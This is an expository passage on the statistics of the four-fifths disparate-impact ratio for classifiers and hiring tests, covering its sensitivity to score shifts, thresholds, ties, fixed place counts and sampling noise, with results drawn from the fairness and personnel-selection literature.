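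Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study selection when a decision maker can judge one group less precisely than another, as might an employer who has interviewed few women for executive jobs. In their model, both groups have the same normal distribution of true quality, and the decision maker sees unbiased estimates with more noise for one group. When the decision maker selects the candidates with the highest estimates, the group with the more precise estimates has the lower selection rate if fewer than half of all candidates are selected, and the higher rate if more than half are.

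A low ratio in this model comes only from measurement error. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, for single-stage selection, requiring equal selection rates always raises the average quality of the selected candidates, and requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 never lowers it. Some of the noisier group's members got in through lucky estimates, and the requirement can replace them with better candidates. The proof assumes that the groups are equal in true quality and that the estimates are unbiased. An auditor of an actual classifier would have to establish both separately.

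An adversary could lower D more than random noise would. Suppose the adversary can change each person's score by up to δ. Starting from parity, the adversary can make D as low as possible by raising the scores of everyone in one group who is within δ below the threshold and lowering the scores of everyone in the other group who is within δ above it. This gives the same D as shifting all of the first group's scores up by δ and all of the second group's down by δ, because shifting scores farther from the threshold doesn't change the selection rates.

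The adversary therefore doesn't need to change most of the scores. If scores are normally distributed, the selection rate is 1% and δ is 0.05 standard deviations, altering about 0.14% of the scores in one group and 0.13% in the other is enough to lower D from 1 to 0.77. An auditor who compared the old and new scores would find more than 99.8% of them identical.

### Tied and rounded scores

The hazard rate assumes that scores vary continuously, but many classifiers produce ties. A decision tree, for instance, sorts people into a limited number of categories and gives everyone in a category the same score. When that score reaches the threshold, everyone with that score crosses at once.

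Suppose a classifier gives scores to two decimal places and selects everyone who scores at least 0.90, which is ten people from each group of 1,000. Another five people in group A, and nobody in group B, score 0.89. Raising everyone's score by 0.009 selects nobody new. Raising everyone's score by 0.01 brings in all five, so the classifier selects 15 people from group A and ten from group B, and D falls from 1 to 0.67. The same increase for both groups changes D because the people with the next-highest score all happen to be in group A.

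When scores are tied, a derivative can't measure sensitivity, because it is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Sensitivity depends on how many people from each group have the score values on either side of the threshold. Rounding can also move the threshold unintentionally. If an employer rounds scores to whole numbers before applying a threshold of 70, everyone who scored 69.5 or higher passes. If the employer rounds only one group's scores, perhaps because two testing centres record results differently, that group gets an advantage of up to half a point at the threshold.

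### When the number of places is fixed

Employers often fill a fixed number of places with the highest-scoring applicants, so the threshold adjusts to the scores. Arbuzov points out that raising the whole pool's scores then doesn't change how many people get in, but would admit more people if the threshold were set in advance. In Arbuzov's simulation of 100 candidates for ten places, selection by rank achieved 96% of the best possible quality however far the average score had drifted. A threshold set in advance achieved only between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places unfilled.

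When the number of places is fixed, a shift in one group's scores that gains it a place also takes a place from the other group. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and ten of the 20 places. If one place moves from one group to the other, the groups have 11 and 9, and D is 9/11 = 0.82. If two places move, they have 12 and 8, and D is 0.67. With 1,000 places split equally, 56 would have to move before D fell below 0.8. If a threshold set in advance selects ten people from each group, one group can gain a person without the other losing one. D is then 10/11 = 0.91, and one group would have to gain three people for D to fall below 0.8.

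Fixing the number of places makes the ratio only slightly more sensitive to scores. Suppose group A's scores rise just enough for two more of its members to reach the old threshold. If the threshold stays the same, 12 people from group A and 10 from the other group are selected, and D is 0.83. If there are only 20 places, the employer has to turn away the two lowest scorers among the 22. On average, one comes from each group, which leaves 11 and 9 people selected and a D of 0.82.

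The formula for ln R leads to the same conclusion. If the two groups start out identical in size and score distribution and group A's scores then rise by δ, the threshold must rise by about δ/2 to keep the total number selected constant. Relative to the new threshold, group A has gained δ/2 and group B has lost δ/2, so ln R changes by hδ, as it would have with the old threshold.

The size of the groups also affects how much moving one place changes D. If group A has 200 applicants and two places, and group B has 1,800 applicants and 18 places, both rates are 1%. Moving one place from group B to group A makes the rates 1.5% for A and 0.94% for B, so D is 0.63. Moving one from A to B instead makes them 0.5% and 1.06%, so D is 0.47.

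When people are tied for the last places, the rule for breaking ties can decide the verdict without any change in scores. Suppose an employer has 20 places. Eight people from each group have clearly earned one, and four more from each group are tied for the remaining four. If the rule gives all four to one group, the groups end up with 12 and 8 places and D is 0.67. If it splits them evenly, D is 1.

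### A bound on the rate difference, and why it fails for the ratio

Since only people near the threshold can cross it, we might hope to prove that two similar classifiers treat groups similarly. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove this for several measures of fairness. They wanted to know how much fairness could be reduced by differential privacy, a guarantee that a published model reveals very little about whether any particular person's data was used to train it. Developers usually provide this guarantee by adding noise to the model.

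One of their measures is F, a group's selection rate minus the selection rate of the whole population. They prove that, for any two models,

change in F ≤ χ × distance between the models

The distance is measured between the models' parameters, the numbers set during training. The constant χ (chi) depends on the group and on one of the two models. It is the average of L/|ρ| over the whole population plus its average within the group. |ρ| (rho) is a person's margin, or how far their score is from the point where the model's decision would change, and L is how fast the margin can change as the parameters change. A group whose members have small margins has a larger constant, so the guarantee can be much weaker for one group than for another.

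A person's decision can differ between the models only if their margin is at most L times the distance between the models, so the share of people who get a different decision is no larger than the share with margins that small. This bound is a conservative version of multiplying density by δ that allows for people on both sides of the threshold. Mangold and colleagues then derive the constant χ by applying Markov's inequality, which uses the average of a positive quantity to limit how often it can be large.

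Mangold and colleagues assume that the average of L/|ρ| is finite, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If the scores have a positive, continuous density at the threshold, as normal, logistic and uniform scores do, so many people have margins close to zero that the population average of 1/|ρ| is infinite. The bound then guarantees nothing unless L shrinks for those people. The average over a finite sample is still finite as long as nobody is exactly on the boundary. Mangold and colleagues also give a tighter bound that uses an exponential of the margin instead of its inverse and remains useful in the continuous case.

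They calculated the resulting bounds on the change in F for logistic regression models trained on two large data sets. For CelebA, which contains labelled pictures of celebrities, the bound was 0.0975 with 182,339 training examples. For folktables, which comes from US census surveys, it was 0.0026 with about 1.5 million. Each bound is an average over two groups and holds with 99% probability. The fairness levels of the noisy models they trained varied less than the bounds allowed.

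These guarantees limit differences between rates and are much less reassuring about ratios. A bound that averages 0.0026 over two groups allows the gap between their selection rates to change by up to 0.0052, or about half a percentage point. If both rates start at about 50%, D cannot fall below roughly 0.99. If a classifier with the same bound selected 2% of the group with the higher rate, a gap of that size would mean a D of 0.74.

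Stricter selection can tighten the bound on the difference in selection rates while making their ratio less stable. With normally distributed scores, the bound is about 15 times tighter at a selection rate of 1% than at 50%, because fewer people can cross the threshold. But the rate itself is 50 times lower, so the bound is larger relative to the rate and the ratio can move more.

No single constant can limit the change in D per unit of score shift in general. Suppose both groups have uniform scores and a selection rate of s, and their scores shift by δ in opposite directions, with δ no larger than s. The difference in selection rates becomes 2δ at every threshold, so a constant of 2 limits it. But D falls by 2δ/(s + δ), or 2/(s + δ) per unit of δ. With a δ of 0.005, the fall per unit is about 4 when s is 50% and about 133 when s is 1%. It exceeds any fixed constant when s and δ are small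 enough.

One remedy is to assume that selection never becomes too rare. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) makes this assumption for the related problem of finding a classifier with a high D when the data put some people in the wrong group. Its guarantee requires that, for each group, the probability that a person both belongs to the group and is selected by the ideal fair classifier is at least some positive number λ (lambda). The bound on the risk of accepting an unfair classifier shrinks exponentially with λ²n, where n is the number of people in the data. For two equally large groups, λ can be at most 0.25 if the selection rates are 50%, and at most 0.005 if they are 1%, so keeping λ²n the same at the lower rate would take 2,500 times as much data.

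Another remedy is to limit the hazard rate instead of the selection rate. For logistic scores in standard units, the hazard rate is never more than 1, so shifting the two groups' scores by δ in opposite directions from parity cannot bring D below e^(−2δ), however few people the classifier selects. A similar guarantee holds for exponential scores, but not for normal or uniform scores, because their hazard rates have no upper limit.

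## Why does the ratio change when selection becomes stricter?

Raising the threshold by one point changes the selection rates exactly as lowering everyone's score by one point would. D usually changes as a result, even if no noise or retraining has altered anyone's score. For example, an employer can pass the four-fifths comparison when interviewing the top half of applicants, but fail it when interviewing only the top tenth on the same scores. This drift is predictable, unlike the instability that comes from changes in scores, because anyone who knows how each group's scores are distributed can calculate D at every threshold in advance.

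### Which group loses more when the threshold rises

When the threshold rises by a small amount δ, both score shifts in the previous section's formula for ln R equal −δ. With A as the named group and B as the comparison group, the formula becomes

change in ln R ≈ (h_B − h_A) × δ

R therefore falls if group A has the higher hazard rate.

Suppose both groups have normal scores with the same spread, and group A's mean is d standard deviations lower than group B's. Any threshold is then further above group A's mean than above group B's. The hazard rate of normal scores rises with that distance, so raising the threshold always removes a larger proportion of group A's selected members than of group B's. R therefore keeps falling as the threshold rises, and approaches zero.

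D falls as selection becomes stricter, even when the gap between the groups' means stays at d = 0.2, or three points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. D is 0.84 when the higher-scoring group's selection rate is 50%, 0.69 at 10%, 0.58 at 1% and 0.50 at 0.1%.

D changes slowly as the threshold rises, compared with the movements in the previous section. At a selection rate of 1%, the two groups' hazard rates are close, at 2.67 and 2.85. Raising the threshold by 0.05 standard deviations therefore lowers D only from 0.576 to 0.571, although it lowers the higher-scoring group's selection rate from 1% to 0.87%. Shifting two identical groups' scores in opposite directions by 0.05 standard deviations each lowers D from 1 to 0.77.

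### The published table

Personnel psychologists have tabulated this relationship since the 1990s. *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) extends earlier tables by Sackett and Wilk so that employers can estimate the ratio before using a test. The table below gives some of its values, all for normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups. The percentages are the selection rates of the higher-scoring group, and the last column recalculates the 1% values without rounding the selection rates first.

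| d | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1%, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The last two columns differ because Sackett and colleagues rounded each selection rate to a tenth of a percentage point before dividing. With d = 0.1, the lower-scoring group's rate is about 0.76%, which they rounded to 0.8%. That was enough to turn a failing ratio of 0.76 into a passing one of 0.80. (Their text also states that the ratio rises with d at a given selection rate, but the table shows that it falls.)

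When the selection rate is 50%, D drops to 0.8 at a d of about 0.25. The d needed is about 0.12 at a rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. The first two gaps are slightly smaller than the previous section's 0.28 and 0.13 because here the higher-scoring group's rate stays fixed and only the other group's falls. Course notes on Sackett and Wilk's work, *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, give 0.25 for a rate of 50% and 0.14 for 10%. The 0.14 is a little too high, since D is already 0.78 at that gap.

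Employers sometimes try to reduce d by adding tests on which the groups score alike. Sackett et al. found that many of their colleagues expected a test with a d of 1 and another with a d of 0 to combine into a d of 0.5. If the tests are uncorrelated, the result is 0.71, because combining them also narrows the spread of scores within each group. Even with four such tests added, d is still 0.45. The disparate-impact ratio would then be about 0.65 at a selection rate of 50%, and 0.42 at 10%.

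Selecting more people is an easier way to reach a ratio of 0.8. With d = 0.2, D reaches 0.8 once the higher-scoring group's selection rate is about 36%. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer might choose a threshold that equalizes the selection rates even though the ranking still strongly favours one group. If the employer then uses the ranking to choose among the people above the threshold, the first-stage ratio won't reflect the disparity at the second stage.

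### The ratio of rejection rates moves the other way

As selection becomes stricter, both groups' rejection rates approach 100%, so their ratio approaches 1. For normal scores with d = 0.2, dividing the lower rejection rate by the higher gives 0.86 when the higher-scoring group's selection rate is 50%, 0.97 at 10% and 0.996 at 1%. Over the same range, D, the ratio of selection rates, falls from 0.84 to 0.58. Someone who looked only at rejection rates would conclude that the groups' outcomes were converging.

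*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) illustrates this mirror effect with a test that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. If the examiners lower the passing score until only 5% of the first group fails, about 13% of the second group fails. The ratio of pass rates rises from 0.79 to 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold. But the second group, which used to fail 1.85 times as often as the first, now fails 2.6 times as often.

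Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about the pattern since 1987, also finds it in real data. In 2004, 92.8% of white Americans and 82.2% of Black Americans had incomes above 75% of the poverty line, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.89. Raising the cutoff to 125% of the line, using the same income data, lowers the shares to 85.1% and 69.0% and the ratio to 0.81. The Black-to-white ratio of the shares below the cutoff also falls, from 2.48 to 2.08.

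Regulators who overlook this can create contradictory incentives. Scanlan recounts that federal regulators encouraged mortgage lenders to relax their criteria because of large racial differences in rejection rates. Relaxing criteria tends to reduce the relative difference in approval rates but increase the relative difference in rejection rates. The regulators kept judging lenders by rejection rates, so lenders who followed their advice became more likely to be sued.

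In employment law, the choice between the two ratios has mattered most when rejection is rare. Gastwirth (1992), in *Employment Discrimination*, discusses *Council 31 v. Ward*, in which an employer laid off 130 of 1,512 Black employees and 87 of 2,900 white employees. The layoff rates were 8.6% and 3%, a ratio of 0.35, which clearly fails. The employer pointed out that the ratio of retention rates was 0.94, which passes. Gastwirth objects that the retention ratio would have passed even if everyone laid off had been Black. By these counts, 86% of the Black employees would have kept their jobs in that case, compared with 100% of the white employees.

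For the same reason, a four-fifths comparison of rejection rates is useless when few people are selected. If neither group's selection rate is above 20%, both rejection rates are at least 80%, so their ratio cannot fall below 0.8. An employer who selected 1% of one group and nobody from the other would have a rejection ratio of 0.99 and a D of 0.

### When the drift weakens or reverses

Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, reject Scanlan's claim that the pattern is essentially universal. They prove that both ratios move as he describes if the distributions satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio condition. This condition holds when the lower-scoring group's density divided by the higher-scoring group's density never rises as the score rises. Lambert and Subramanian (2014), in *Disparities in socio-economic outcomes*, had already related the pattern to a similar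 ordering of the two groups' distributions.

When the named group is the lower-scoring one, R is the average of the quotient over the selected members of the higher-scoring group. Raising the threshold removes the lowest scorers among them, who have the largest quotients, so the average cannot rise. Averaging the quotient over the rejected members of the higher-scoring group gives the ratio of rejection rates. Raising the threshold adds people with smaller quotients to that average, which lowers it towards 1.

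If the groups' distributions differ only by a shift, the condition holds for every shift exactly when the logarithm of the density is concave, which Bagnoli and Bergstrom's result also requires. This rules out Pareto and lognormal scores, as well as Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails. The next table gives D for two groups whose scores are shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, with the higher-scoring group's selection rate at the top. The Pareto scores again have β = 3.

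| Distribution of scores | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Logistic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Exponential | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pareto | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

For logistic scores, D never falls below about 0.70, because both groups' hazard rates approach the same limit. Exponential scores have a constant hazard rate, so D stays the same as selection becomes stricter. Pareto scores have a falling hazard rate, so stricter selection brings the groups closer to parity.

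Differences in spread can matter more than the shape of the tail. In one of Thomas and Hettmansperger's examples, the higher-scoring group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other group has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. When the first group's selection rate is 50%, the second group's rate is lower and D is 0.93. As the threshold rises, the second group's wider spread makes up for its lower mean. The selection rates are equal at about 16%, and at higher thresholds the second group's rate is higher. When the first group's rate is 1%, the second group's is 1.37%, so D is 0.73 and the employer fails, this time because the group with the higher mean is selected less often. Emelianov and colleagues' result about noisy estimates works the same way, because noise widens a group's spread.

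If the lower-scoring group has the narrower spread, D falls faster as selection becomes stricter. The course notes on Sackett and Wilk mention this as a problem with bonus points, which add a constant to one group's scores. An employer could use a bonus to make the groups' average scores equal and still have a D far below 1 when selecting only the best applicants. For example, if the means are equal but the standard deviations are 0.9 and 1, D is 1 when both groups' selection rates are 50%, 0.77 when the wider group's rate is 10%, and 0.49 when it is 1%.

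A large gap in average scores can outweigh a small difference in spread. Thomas and Hettmansperger use average SAT reading scores of 429 for African American students and 531 for white students, with standard deviations of 103 and 100. If scores are normally distributed with these values, the ratio falls from 0.68 at a threshold of 400 to 0.28 at 550 and 0.20 at 600. The wider spread of the lower-scoring group would eventually give it the higher selection rate, but only at thresholds above about 3,900, and the test's maximum score is 800.

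### Comparing systems that select different shares

Two classifiers can have different ratios even if the underlying gap between the groups is the same. Scanlan imagines four employers who hire 20%, 40%, 70% and 80% of an advantaged group, and 9.0%, 22.6%, 51.0% and 63.4% of a disadvantaged group. D rises from 0.45 for the first employer to 0.79 for the last, so the most selective employer looks worst. Ratios of rejection rates reverse this order, and differences between hiring rates make the employer who hires 70% of the advantaged group look worst. Scanlan argues that there is no basis for calling any of the employers more biased than another, because he generated all four pairs of rates from normal distributions half a standard deviation apart.

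He proposes working backwards from the two selection rates to the gap in means. If z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the distribution below it, then

estimated d = z(q) − z(p)

Of Raghavan and Kim's two employers, the one who fails the four-fifths rule has the smaller estimated gap between groups. That employer hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, which gives an estimated gap of only 0.12 standard deviations. The employer who passes hires 90% and 73%, which gives a gap of 0.67.

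Scanlan also applies the method to the share of American pupils suspended more than once. In preschool, the rates were 0.15% for white children and 0.67% for Black children, a ratio of 4.4. From kindergarten through high school, they were 2.23% and 6.72%, a ratio of 3.0. The estimated gaps were almost the same, at 0.49 standard deviations in preschool and 0.51 in the later grades, although the preschool ratio caused particular alarm.

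The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. In Thomas and Hettmansperger's example with unequal spreads, the estimated gap is 0.09 when the first group's selection rate is 50%, but 0.12 in the other direction when the rate is 1%, even though the scores are the same. Scanlan acknowledges that the true distributions are rarely known. Thomas and Hettmansperger criticize him most strongly for extending the argument to arrest warrants in Ferguson, Missouri, because there is no evidence of any underlying score there, let alone a normally distributed one.

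Much of this difficulty goes away with classifiers because they produce scores. Anyone with the scores can set each system's threshold to select the same share of applicants and then compare the ratios, without assuming any particular distribution. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) does roughly this for a hiring model called Match Score and several large language models, using about 10,000 hiring records. For each system, it calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, so every system selects about half of the candidates.

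Those ratios can be compared with one another, but they may be higher than the ratio an employer would get if it selected far fewer people. If a system's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and it selects 45% of one group and 50% of the other, D is 0.90. With the same scores, D would be just under 0.80 if the employer selected 10% of the higher-scoring group, and 0.71 if it selected 1%.

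## How much can the ratio swing through chance alone?

A classifier's disparate-impact ratio can change every month even if its scoring method and threshold stay the same all year, because different people apply. This variation matters more when the selection rate is lower. If a classifier selects about ten people from a group each month, two or three unusually strong applicants can raise the group's selection rate by about a quarter.

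Suppose the classifier selects each applicant from group A with probability a and each applicant from group B with probability b, independently of everyone else. These probabilities are the true rates, the shares it would select from a very long run of similar applicants. An auditor sees only the observed rates, the shares selected in one batch.

### The variance of ln R

If group A has n_A applicants, its selected count has an average of n_A × a and a variance of n_A × a(1 − a). The observed rate is the count divided by n_A, so its variance is a(1 − a)/n_A. A small change in a rate changes its natural logarithm by the change divided by the rate. Dividing the variance by a² therefore gives

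variance of ln(observed rate) ≈ (1 − a)/(n_A × a)

The denominator is the group's expected selected count. The logarithm of R is the difference between the two groups' log rates, and the variances of independent quantities add up:

variance of ln R ≈ (1 − a)/(expected selections from A) + (1 − b)/(expected selections from B)

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of methods for lawyers and their statisticians, gives the same formula with observed rates in place of true ones. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives the large-sample distribution of the ratio for classifiers. Before that, researchers studying classifiers had often just averaged over repeated samples of the data.

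When few people are selected, 1 − a and 1 − b are close to 1, and the variance is roughly one over the number selected from the first group plus one over the number selected from the second. The number of applicants therefore hardly matters. Ten selections from 1,000 applicants contribute 0.0990 to the variance, and ten from 100,000 contribute 0.1000.

A large group can't offset the chance variation from a small one. Suppose 200 people apply from group A and 1,800 from group B, and both true selection rates are 10%. Group A's 20 expected selections contribute 0.045 to the variance, and group B's 180 contribute 0.005. D then has about a 32% chance of falling below 0.8. Even an unlimited number of applicants from group B would only reduce that to 29%.

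### Two groups of 1,000 with equal true rates

When the true rates are equal, ln R varies around zero. D is below 0.8 when ln R is more than 0.223 from zero in either direction, since ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223. If ln R is approximately normal, its standard deviation determines how often D falls below 0.8 by chance. The table gives the probability of this false alarm for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The last two columns give the group sizes that would hold it to 5%.

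| True rate in both groups | Expected selections per group | Standard deviation of ln R | Chance that D is below 0.8 | Selections per group for a 5% chance | Applicants per group for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.045 | under one in a million | 77 | 154 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.134 | 10% | 139 | 1,390 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.445 | 62% | 153 | 15,300 |

At a 1% selection rate, an even-handed classifier is more likely to fail the four-fifths comparison than to pass it. As the selection rate falls from 50% to 1%, the number of selections needed for a reliable result doubles, but the number of applicants needed grows a hundredfold.

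Chance can easily hide the effect of a small change in scores. At a selection rate of 1%, the opposite shifts of 0.05 standard deviations described earlier lower D to 0.77. Even without those shifts, more than half of audits with 1,000 applicants per group would produce a D below 0.77.

### Where the normal approximation fails

With two groups of 1,000 and a true rate of 1%, we can check the approximation by adding up the exact binomial probabilities of every pair of selected counts. The chance that D is below 0.8 is 60.6%, compared with 61.6% from the formula. In another 3.6% of cases, such as when one group has eight selections and the other has ten, D is exactly 0.8, which passes under the agencies' rule.

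A common rule of thumb, repeated in the 2023 review, is that the normal approximation to a binomial count is adequate if a group is expected to have at least five people selected and at least five rejected. At a 1% selection rate, each group would need at least 500 applicants.

The formula is much less accurate below that level. If the true rate is 0.1%, each group of 1,000 has one expected selection, and the formula gives an 87% chance that D falls below 0.8. The exact chance is 69%, with a 17% chance of a pass and a 14% chance that neither group has any selections, which leaves D undefined (0/0). In 60% of cases at least one group has no selections, so ln R has no finite value and its variance means little.

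Low counts also cause problems for the other standard method, which works with R directly instead of its logarithm. Suppose a classifier selects two of 1,000 people in one group and four of 1,000 in the other, so R is 0.5. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.35 to 1.35, although a ratio of rates cannot be negative. Calculating the interval for ln R and converting it back gives 0.09 to 2.7. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) gives a similar example that estimates a proportion among people who earn at least a given wage. As that wage rises, fewer people remain in the denominator, and the interval eventually extends below zero.

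The 2023 review recommends the log ratio for samples of about 50 people or fewer and the direct ratio for larger ones. It compares both methods and a test of the difference between rates, using the incomes of Black and white households in all 50 states. The log ratio and the difference test disagreed in 21 of 1,500 comparisons, all with samples of 10 to 52 households, for which the direct ratio often gave erratic results. The review recommends the direct ratio for larger samples partly because it is more conservative, meaning less likely to find a disparity.

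The cutoff of 50 people suits the review's housing data, where the rates are fairly high, but not a highly selective classifier. The example with two and four selections has 2,000 applicants and still produces an impossible interval. The expected number of people selected is a better guide to which method to use.

### Jumps when one person is added

A larger sample normally makes a rate more reliable, but at low counts the improvement is uneven. Briscoe and colleagues simulated a classifier's selection rate for multiracial people in US census data by drawing samples of different sizes. The range of likely rates narrowed overall as the samples grew, but in jumps, because a group of n people can only have a rate of 0/n, 1/n, 2/n and so on.

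The four-fifths threshold makes these jumps larger. Suppose the comparison group is so large that its observed rate is almost exactly its true rate of 1%. A smaller group then passes if its rate is from 0.8% to 1.25%. With 125 members, it passes only if the classifier selects exactly one of them. With 126 to 159 members, it cannot pass, because one selection is too few and two are too many (0.79% and 1.59% for a group of 126). If the smaller group's true rate is also 1%, adding the 126th person raises its chance of failing from 64% to 100%.

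Briscoe and colleagues propose the MATCH test, which means judging a small group's result by how often a group of that size would get it at the reference group's selection rate. For 126 people and a reference rate of 1%, the chance of one selection or none is 64%, so one selection is an ordinary result even though D is 0.79.

Similar jumps occur when an employer has a fixed number of places. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have identical score distributions. With 20 places, D passes if the groups get ten each or split them 11 to 9, and the chance of a failure is 50%. With 21 places, only an 11 to 10 split passes, because a 12 to 9 split gives a ratio of 0.75, and the chance of a failure rises to 66%. With 19 places, it is 65%.

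### Why equal groups look unequal

When the true rates are equal, the true value of D is 1, and a chance gap in either direction lowers the observed D. With groups of 1,000, the observed D averages 0.72 when the true rates are 1%, 0.90 when they are 10%, and 0.97 when they are 50%.

Averaging D over many small audits doesn't remove this downward bias. If group A gets 8 selections in one audit and 12 in the next, while group B gets 12 and then 8, the two values of ln R cancel out, but D is 0.67 both times. Averaging R is biased upward. At a true rate of 1%, the average R is about 1.13 whichever group is in the numerator, because a low count in the denominator raises R by more than an equally unusual high count lowers it. Of the three measures, only ln R has an average close to its value when the rates are equal, which is zero.

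Rajkumar (2022), in *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators*, examined the problem for LinkedIn by simulating 100,000 samples of a million people, half in each group. When the true selection rates were 5% and 10%, the estimates of the disparate-impact ratio, D, followed a normal curve. When both rates were 10%, the estimates were sharply skewed to the left, even with a million people. The standard method for finding the distribution of a ratio treats it as a smooth function of the rates, but D has a sharp ridge where the rates are equal.

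The skew persists in large samples, but the error it causes becomes small. In Rajkumar's simulation with equal rates, the average D should be about 0.995. When few people are selected, both the skew and the error are large.

One of his remedies replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, which restores the normal curve but estimates a slightly different quantity. Another uses one part of the data to decide which group has the lower rate and a separate part to calculate the ratio. The ratio can then exceed 1, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out.

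The bias gets worse with more groups, because the ratio compares the lowest rate with the highest and chance has more opportunities to produce an extreme value. If five groups of 1,000 people all have a true selection rate of 1%, the highest and lowest selected counts average about 14 and 6.5, for a ratio of less than 0.5.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested this with simulated data on 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups. They tried six measures of disparity, including the highest group's value divided by the lowest group's, which is the inverse of D. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model would therefore seem less fair when tested on 40 language groups than on 15 age groups, even if the true disparities were the same.

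Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, made the problem worse in simulations by Lum and colleagues. The method repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the measure each time. The observed data already contain chance differences between the groups, and resampling adds more. When 100 groups all had the same true performance, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups did not contain the true value, zero, in any of 1,000 simulations. When the researchers subtracted the expected effect of both sources of chance variation, the intervals contained zero in more than 99% of simulations.

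The correction changed the conclusions about a model trained on the Adult data set, which contains census records for 48,842 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's ability to identify high earners varied by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The correction applies to the variance between groups and doesn't directly provide a corrected D.

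### False alarms in studies of employee selection

Management researchers noticed the problem soon after the Uniform Guidelines came out. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated how often the rule would give the wrong answer for two and three groups with various true pass rates. He found that it would often flag employers whose groups had equal chances and miss many that did discriminate. He also calculated, for up to ten groups with equal chances, how many applicants each group would need before the expected lowest pass rate was at least four-fifths of the highest.

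In a companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, Boardman (1979) computed exact probabilities for both kinds of error when the number of places is fixed in advance. His conclusions were similar to Greenberg's, according to the 2023 review.

When selection rates are low, chance can make a classifier with unequal true rates pass an audit and one with equal true rates fail. Suppose the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, with 1,000 applicants per group. The classifier still passes, with an observed D of at least 0.8, in about 15% of audits. If both true rates are 1%, it passes in 39%. A pass is therefore only 2.6 times as likely when the true rates are equal as when one is twice the other.

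Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who screen applicants in two stages. In their first study, minority and majority applicants had identical score distributions, and the applicant pools had 200, 400 or 2,000 people. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and a selection rate of 10% or 30% on the test, the four-fifths rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time.

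A simpler, one-stage case helps explain these numbers. If 24 of 200 applicants belong to the minority and the employer hires the top 20, the expected number of minority hires is 2.4. The employer passes with two or more minority hires and fails with one or none, which happens 27% of the time. The result depends on two or three people, even with 200 applicants.

In their second study, Roth and colleagues gave the groups realistic differences in average scores. Employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview then violated the rule about 75% of the time. A low ratio is much more common when there is a real difference, but the ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether chance or a real difference produced it.

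### Significance tests and their power

Roth and colleagues also tried requiring both a ratio below four-fifths and a statistically significant difference. They used Fisher's exact test for the pools of 200 and 400 and a chi-squared test for the pools of 2,000. The added requirement eliminated many of the false alarms.

However, adding a significance test makes real disparities harder to detect. Suppose a classifier selects ten of 1,000 people from one group. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if it selects two or fewer of 1,000 from the other group, which means a D of 0.2 or less. In this example, any D above 0.2 and below 0.8 fails the four-fifths comparison but could plausibly be due to chance.

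A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With true rates of 1% and 0.5% and 1,000 applicants per group, the usual test of the difference between two rates has a power of only about 25%. Raising the power to 80% would take about 4,700 applicants per group. If the rates were 50% and 25%, with the same D of 0.5, 58 applicants per group would be enough for 80% power.

Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared how often several tests gave false alarms and how often they detected real differences. They concluded that significance testing was of limited value in small samples because all the tests had low power. A non-significant result based on ten selections is therefore poor evidence that an employer treats the groups equally. According to the 2023 review, Collins and Morris still found the ordinary test of the difference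 between rates a reasonable choice because it balanced false alarms and missed differences fairly well.

An auditor can raise a test's power by accepting more false alarms. Courts use cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%, according to Raghavan and Kim, and the 2023 review argues that the choice should depend on how serious each kind of error is. In its example, a policy harms 60% of 200 households in a protected group and 48% of 257 others. A 5% test of whether the true ratio of these rates exceeds 1.20 would miss a true ratio of 1.40 about 43% of the time. The review calculates that accepting these error rates implies that a false alarm is about 8.5 times as serious as a miss. By the same reasoning, accepting a 5% test that misses a halved selection rate 75% of the time implies that a false alarm is 15 times as serious as a miss.

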